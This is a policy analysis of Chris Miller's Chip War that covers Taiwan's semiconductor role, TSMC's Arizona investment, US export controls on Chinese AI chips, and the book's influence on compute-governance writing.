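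Defense Priorities then compares the cost of losing Taiwan's chips with the cost of a war. A study by RAND, a research organization that often works for the US military, estimated that a year of severe war with China would reduce American GDP by 5 to 10 percent and China's by 25 to 35 percent. Based on the size of the American economy in 2022, the US loss would be roughly $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion, compared with $490 billion in lost sales for all the world's electronics makers. Since war would cost so much more, Defense Priorities questions whether losing the chips would be too much to bear. It also fears that an American military buildup could lead Beijing to attack sooner, before its chances got worse. It recommends easing tensions and building fabs elsewhere in the meantime.

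Lyle Goldstein (2026), of the same think tank, applies the argument to TSMC's American fabs in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He welcomes the fabs but warns that they may come to look like "a large bribe," meant to give Washington an economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He insists that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify American military intervention.

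This is slightly puzzling, because American companies no longer need to get the chips TSMC makes in Arizona from Taiwan. Goldstein accepts that in theory the fabs make the United States less dependent. His worry makes more sense if they can't run for long without TSMC's engineers and research in Taiwan, since a war would then put the American fabs at risk too.

Others think the economic stake is a good reason to care what happens to Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain, and that Washington should use this to make a business case for stability, both at home and to Beijing. At a Taipei forum in June 2026, former National Security Council official David Feith called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and said Washington and Taipei must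 improve deterrence together, according to *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026). He was concerned about underinvestment in asymmetric defense, meaning relatively cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that would increase an invader's losses.

The comparison of costs does not refute this position, because deterrence is meant to make both the war and the chip shortage less likely, so the probabilities matter as well as the size of the losses. In March 2023 Miller put the chance of a major military standoff around Taiwan at 20 percent over five years, and he thought the United States was spending far too little to prevent one. A rough calculation supports him. Twenty percent of $490 billion is $98 billion, two and a half times the $39 billion that Congress had set aside to subsidize American fabs. The calculation favors Miller, because the 20 percent is his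 own guess, a standoff might not stop every fab for a year, and the subsidies could prevent only part of the loss.

The calculation supports spending on fabs, which Defense Priorities also wants. But figures about chips can't settle the main disagreement between Miller and Defense Priorities, which is over spending on weapons. Miller blames the United States for letting its military advantage over China shrink, while Defense Priorities thinks that trying to restore it could provoke a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

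Miller also doesn't rest the case for defending Taiwan mainly on chips, since he says the American commitment is older than the industry and peace in the Taiwan Strait is about far more than chip supply. The defense treaty of 1954 did come four years before the first chip, but it ended in 1980, and Washington has since been deliberately vague about whether it would fight.

### What Arizona changes

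TSMC's Arizona project has grown much larger since *Chip War* came out. According to TSMC, the planned investment started at $12 billion, rose to about $40 billion for two fabs by December 2022, and reached $165 billion in March 2025. *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026) reports that TSMC added another $100 billion in July 2026, as soaring demand brought it record profits. That brought the total to $265 billion for 12 plants that will make or package chips, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

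C. C. Wei, now TSMC's chairman as well as its chief executive, announced another $100 billion of US investment at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, according to reports of December 4, 2026. 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026) reported that he joked he had to add that much every time he met President Trump. Trump added the $100 billion to the existing $265 billion, and Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) gave a potential total of $365 billion.

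The higher figure counted the July pledge twice. *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its official investment "remains US$265 billion." *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a White House official still repeated the higher figure. Because TSMC is making the investment, the correct total is $265 billion.

That is about three-quarters of the $350 billion that the 2021 report estimated it would cost to replace all of Taiwan's foundries. It will not buy three-quarters of their capacity, because fabs have become more expensive and TSMC has kept building in Taiwan. After the July announcement, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's economy minister has also said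 that American capacity will never match Taiwan's. Taiwanese officials have a reason to say so, since the shield weakens as production moves abroad. But Miller, who has no such reason, also expected American subsidies to raise the US share while leaving the world highly dependent on Taiwan for the foreseeable future.

How much leading-edge output would survive a complete stoppage in Taiwan depends on TSMC's share of world capacity and on how much of TSMC's capacity is outside Taiwan. If TSMC has 90 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity, with 5 percent of that in Arizona and the rest in Taiwan, then 85.5 percent of the world total is in Taiwan and 14.5 percent would survive.

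| Case | TSMC's share of world leading-edge capacity | Part of TSMC's capacity in Arizona | World output that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Today, Arizona share assumed | 90% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Halfway to TSMC's projection | 90% | 15% | 23.5% |
| TSMC's projection | 90% | 30% | 37% |

The 5 percent is an assumption for a campus still largely under construction, though AMD says it has already shipped millions of server processors with chips made there. If the true figure is lower, the surviving share is closer to 10 percent. The 30 percent is TSMC's April 2025 projection for its 2-nanometer and later chips once the $165 billion plan was complete, and the July expansion may raise it. Even at 30 percent, a stoppage would remove almost two-thirds of the world's leading-edge output.

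The estimate for today counts TSMC's 4-nanometer chips from Arizona as leading-edge, in line with the 2021 report's cutoff. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have since moved on to 2-nanometer chips, and if only those count as leading-edge, Arizona currently makes none.

AI companies would probably fare worse than the table suggests. Most of the surviving capacity today belongs to Samsung and Intel, and a chip designed for TSMC's process needs substantial redesign before another company can make it. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory, and TSMC lists its two Arizona packaging plants among plans still underway. Nvidia might get almost no new AI chips for some months after a complete stoppage.

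## Chips as a point of control: the book's place in policy and AI governance

A stoppage in Taiwan would cut everyone off from advanced chips at once. Miller's fourth claim is that a government can deliberately do much the same to a single company or country. To do so, it needs a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Miller explained the idea to the journalist Ezra Klein in *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World* (2023). Many countries sell oil, but usually only a couple of companies can do the most advanced work at each step in making an advanced chip, from the design software to the machines to the fab, because the work is so expensive and difficult.

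### How Huawei lost access to TSMC

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, designed its own phone processors and paid TSMC to make them. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a license. TSMC, which isn't American, kept making Huawei's chips. A year later the department extended the rule to foreign fabs that used American machines or software to make chips Huawei had designed. TSMC couldn't run its fabs without those machines, so it had to stop supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and made its last shipments in September 2020. Huawei couldn't replace TSMC, because Samsung's fabs depended on the same machines and no Chinese fab could make chips as advanced.

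Miller told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat in December 2022 that Huawei had to shed entire business units, and that China had few short-term ways to help its leading firms in such cases. In an earlier case, after Micron accused the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua of stealing its technology, the first Trump administration barred the company from buying American machines. By Miller's account, this put it out of business overnight. He told Klein that the power of these measures impressed and in some ways surprised policymakers, which explains why the Biden administration continued them.

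The United States owned no part of TSMC's fabs, but it could cut Huawei off from TSMC because the fabs relied on American machines. That power lasts only as long as nobody else sells machines that can replace them. Washington therefore needs Japan and the Netherlands, the other main makers of chipmaking machines, to impose similar export controls. In 2023 Miller said they were doing so, but by late 2025 a House committee was complaining that Japanese and European controls were still weaker than America's.

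### Why controls would work better on China than on the Soviet Union

As Flamm complains, Miller never explains why export controls should hurt China so much more than they hurt the Soviet Union, but Flamm's review gives much of the answer. Western chip companies spun off their machines and materials into separate industries as the industry grew, and anyone trying to copy them had to import more and more. Later the number of leading-edge producers fell from dozens to three. A Chinese fab that wants an extreme ultraviolet machine can only go to ASML. China also has more to lose, since Huawei had built a worldwide phone business on TSMC's chips and no Soviet company had anything comparable. Miller could easily have made this argument if he had paid more attention to the industry's economics.

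If the CIA was right that the Soviet military got the foreign equipment it needed while civilian industry went short, controls on China might also hurt phone makers more than the army. AI may be different because training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, while a missile's guidance system needs only a few, which smugglers can easily supply.

The economist Barry Eichengreen made a different objection in Foreign Affairs in February 2023. He pointed out that Miller draws no conclusion about whether export controls would hold back China's chip industry or provoke Beijing into supporting it more heavily or moving against Taiwan. Timing partly explains this, because Miller finished writing in early 2022, before the most important controls. But he already had the Huawei case, and the harm to one company does not show that China's chip industry ended up weaker.

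Soon after the book came out, Miller told Kuo that the new controls would be "partially effective" at keeping advanced AI chips out of China and "fairly effective" at slowing its progress toward making leading-edge chips, and that China would respond by building more at home. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he proposed judging the controls' success by how well China can make chips, how good its AI models are, and how much of the world's AI infrastructure it supplies. He concluded that the United States had a commanding lead in key areas but might not keep it.

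### What the book could have influenced

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American fabs, in August 2022. *Chip War* came out on October 4. The Biden administration announced its controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines on October 7 and published them in the Federal Register six days later (Bradford, Li and Waxman 2025). Those rules are too long to have been drafted in the three days after the book came out. Officials might have talked to Miller or seen a manuscript earlier, but there is no evidence that this shaped either measure.

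Miller himself gives other causes for the 2022 controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes him as saying that "the real cause" was a conclusion the National Security Council had reached about advanced chips. He told Klein that the administration saw AI systems becoming more powerful than people had expected and couldn't imagine them having no military or intelligence uses.

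The book may well have benefited from the controls more than it influenced them. In Noahpinion's *Interview: Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, the economics writer Noah Smith noted that Miller had been in high demand since the announcement, as the person best placed to explain it. Smith also said he had expected Washington to hold such measures back as a threat to deter China from moving against Taiwan.

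The book could have influenced later policy. The most direct claim that it did comes from *The 'Chip War' under Trump*, a 2025 Politico interview in which the journalist Aaron Mak writes that *Chip War* was "required reading" for the Biden administration while it was implementing the CHIPS Act. The dates fit, since that work went on for more than two years after the book was published. But Mak names no official who read the book and no decision that it changed. The claim is good evidence that the book had a reputation in Washington, but weaker evidence that it changed a policy.

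Klein more clearly learned something from the book. He told his listeners he hadn't really understood why governments can control semiconductors until he read *Chip War*. He is a journalist with a large audience, so the chokepoint argument probably reached many people who hadn't read the book.

Executives and military officers also read the book. It came first in a 2023 Fortune survey of chief executives' reading. Major Brennan Gallagher of the US Air Force reviewed it that year in Joint Force Quarterly, a Pentagon journal, and called it a must-read for anyone unsure why Washington has an interest in protecting Taiwan. Gallagher credits Miller with a "novel justification" for defending the island, based on its fabs. Miller doesn't rest the case for defending Taiwan mainly on chips, so the book may have persuaded some officers of a stronger claim than he makes.

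### What Miller told Congress

In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025, Miller said that leadership in AI depends on computing power, electricity and talent. Testimony shows that a committee regards the witness as an expert, and it puts the witness's recommendations on the record.

China is well ahead in electricity. Some analysts expect it to have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, while large data centers in Virginia may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The United States leads in talent, but by less than before. In 2023 American institutions employed 42 percent of the world's leading AI researchers, many of them Chinese. Chinese researchers have since become much less likely to move to the United States. Miller thinks the easiest thing Congress could do for American AI is to attract more of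 them.

He called the American lead in computing power "commanding" and warned that large sales of advanced chips to China would undermine it. Citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, he said that in 2026 and 2027 China's capacity to make chips below 7 nanometers would be less than 5 percent of the West's. He added that Huawei, which had been cut off from Taiwan's fabs five years earlier, still relied on chips smuggled from Taiwan for most or all of its AI processors.

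Miller then described China's access to only 5 percent of the world's AI computing power as a major roadblock. His figure doesn't support that claim about access, because it estimates only what China can make. Chinese companies also use chips they bought before the controls, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in foreign data centers. China's share is considerably larger in estimates that include these sources.

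| Estimate | What it compares | China's level |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, December 2025 | Capacity to make chips below 7 nm in 2026 and 2027, China and the West | under 5% of the West's |
| AI Frontiers, 2026 | Computing power, China and the US | 8–11% of the US level |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026, looser policy | Computing power available to Chinese firms and installed in the US, 2027 | 14% of the US level |
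| Rhodium Group, December 2026, strict enforcement | The same, 2027 | 8% of the US level |

The second row converts the 9-to-1 and 12-to-1 ratios in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The last two rows convert the 7-to-1 and 12-to-1 ratios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026. None of this contradicts Miller's production figure, which covers only chips below 7 nanometers. Imran Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, reports that Huawei is building fabs in Shenzhen and aims to start commercial 7-nanometer production there as early as this year, but those chips would fall outside Miller's figure. This cutoff also makes the figure less useful, since 7-nanometer chips can run AI too.

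Miller told the Senate he saw no evidence of smuggling on a scale that affected the strategic balance, a judgment that looks weaker now. In November 2026 a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang briefly lost his job over it. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands. At an assumed $35,000 each, that would be almost 300,000 chips, enough for several very large data centers.

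Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would double the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If American computing power is the same in both cases, smuggling, remote access and licensed H200 sales supply about half of what Chinese firms will have. Rhodium doesn't say how much of that half comes from smuggling, so Miller could still be right about smuggling alone.

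Miller had noticed the rental problem early. In his 2025 interview with Mak, he said a key question about American chip deals in the Middle East was who would use the chips remotely. But he told the Senate that Chinese firms' use of foreign data centers was a sign that the controls were working, because the firms couldn't get enough chips at home. Renting can be a sign that the controls work and also a gap in them. The Commerce Department evidently decided that the gap mattered, and in November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power abroad.

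### The H200 decision

Within days of Miller's testimony, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips, but AI Frontiers puts its processing power about 32 percent above that of Huawei's best, the 910C. Trump's adviser David Sacks and others argued that sales would keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips and deprive Huawei of business.

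Miller replied in the Washington Post on December 10, in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (2025). His argument is mostly about which American companies gain. Limits on chip sales cost Nvidia money, he argues, but they help American cloud companies because Chinese competitors can't offer AI services as good. Microsoft and Amazon had therefore supported the Gain AI Act, which would have let Congress block sales, but the White House lobbied against the bill and defeated it. Trump had pointed to the 25 percent fee the government would collect on the chips, and Miller answered that American firms often earn higher margins by selling cloud services. That comparison only works if Chinese cloud companies would use the chips to take customers from American ones, which was plausible but not something Miller demonstrated.

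In January 2026 the administration allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which could mean 2 million chips, according to AI Frontiers. But on April 30, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), that China hadn't bought any of the newly permitted chips. He said Beijing wanted to support its own industry and avoid relying on products that Washington could restrict in a conflict. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports similar reasoning in China and says sales repeatedly stalled even after American approval. By the spring, neither Miller's fear nor Sacks's hope had come true.

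Miller testified about cars at the same hearing. He warned that Chinese-made components could let Beijing spy on American drivers through a car's cameras and microphones, or disable cars by updating their software. He asked Congress to write into law the Commerce Department's power to restrict these components. This is the chokepoint argument with the roles reversed, because the United States would depend on a Chinese supplier.

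### Whether the controls are working

*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that restrictions speed up China's chip industry by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior domestic chips. As evidence, it notes that soon after Trump allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in August 2025, Beijing banned its companies from buying Nvidia products. But the ban fits the opposite view about as well, because turning down available American chips suggests that China wants to be self-sufficient whatever Washington does, and that loosening the controls won't change this.

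Kumar wrote in Fortune (2025), the day after Miller's Senate testimony, that the controls had "barely slowed China down." His claim is reasonable if judged by the quality of AI models, where Lohn said people often put the American lead at only six or seven months. The lead in computing power is still large. Kumar and Miller can therefore reach opposite conclusions by citing different measures from Miller's list of three.

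Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (2026), argues that chokepoints on computing power can't work unless the controls spread to more and more of the digital economy. The November rule on rented computing supports his point about spreading. It doesn't show that the wider controls will fail, and Rhodium's estimates suggest they could have a large effect for at least a year or two. After that, their effect depends on Chinese chipmaking. Under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 could be between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1.

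### The book in writing on AI governance

Researchers on compute governance study how governments could steer or limit AI through the chips and data centers it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a standard work, gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centers are hard to hide. The owner of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain.

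The fourth reason is the chokepoint argument, but it draws little on *Chip War*. In their discussion of the supply chain, Sastry and colleagues cite Miller only for the point that extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They cite other authors, news reports and competition authorities for TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing, ASML's monopoly and Nvidia's dominance in AI chips.

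*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closer to Miller's conclusions. They call Taiwan a "critical chokepoint" and warn that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI, so they want Western countries to build their own fabs for AI chips. They cite no source for the world's dependence on Taiwan, which by 2025 was common knowledge among people who write about AI policy. *Chip War* probably helped spread that knowledge, but citations can't show how much.

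Lennart Heim, a main author on the 2024 paper, joined Miller on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in 2025 to discuss H20 sales to China. The two rely on the same facts but have different goals. Miller wants the United States to keep its lead. Sastry and colleagues want governments to be able to see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. Those rules would have to cover American companies too, because export controls would not prevent someone from training a dangerous model in California.

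The two goals overlap in an argument that Rhodium Group attributes to the AI company Anthropic. If AI systems that build their own successors are dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast companies develop them, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Export controls would then serve safety by giving American developers time. Miller doesn't make this argument. He told the Senate he was "skeptical that we are headed toward an AGI threshold," a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, and expected AI to change the economy gradually over many years.

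That skepticism makes his case for controls harder. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Charles Wessner finds that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. A delay of a few years could be decisive if superintelligence is close. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman argue that in that case Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain. If progress is as gradual as Miller expects, China has time to build its own chip industry. His case then depends on American companies using the delay to win customers they can keep.
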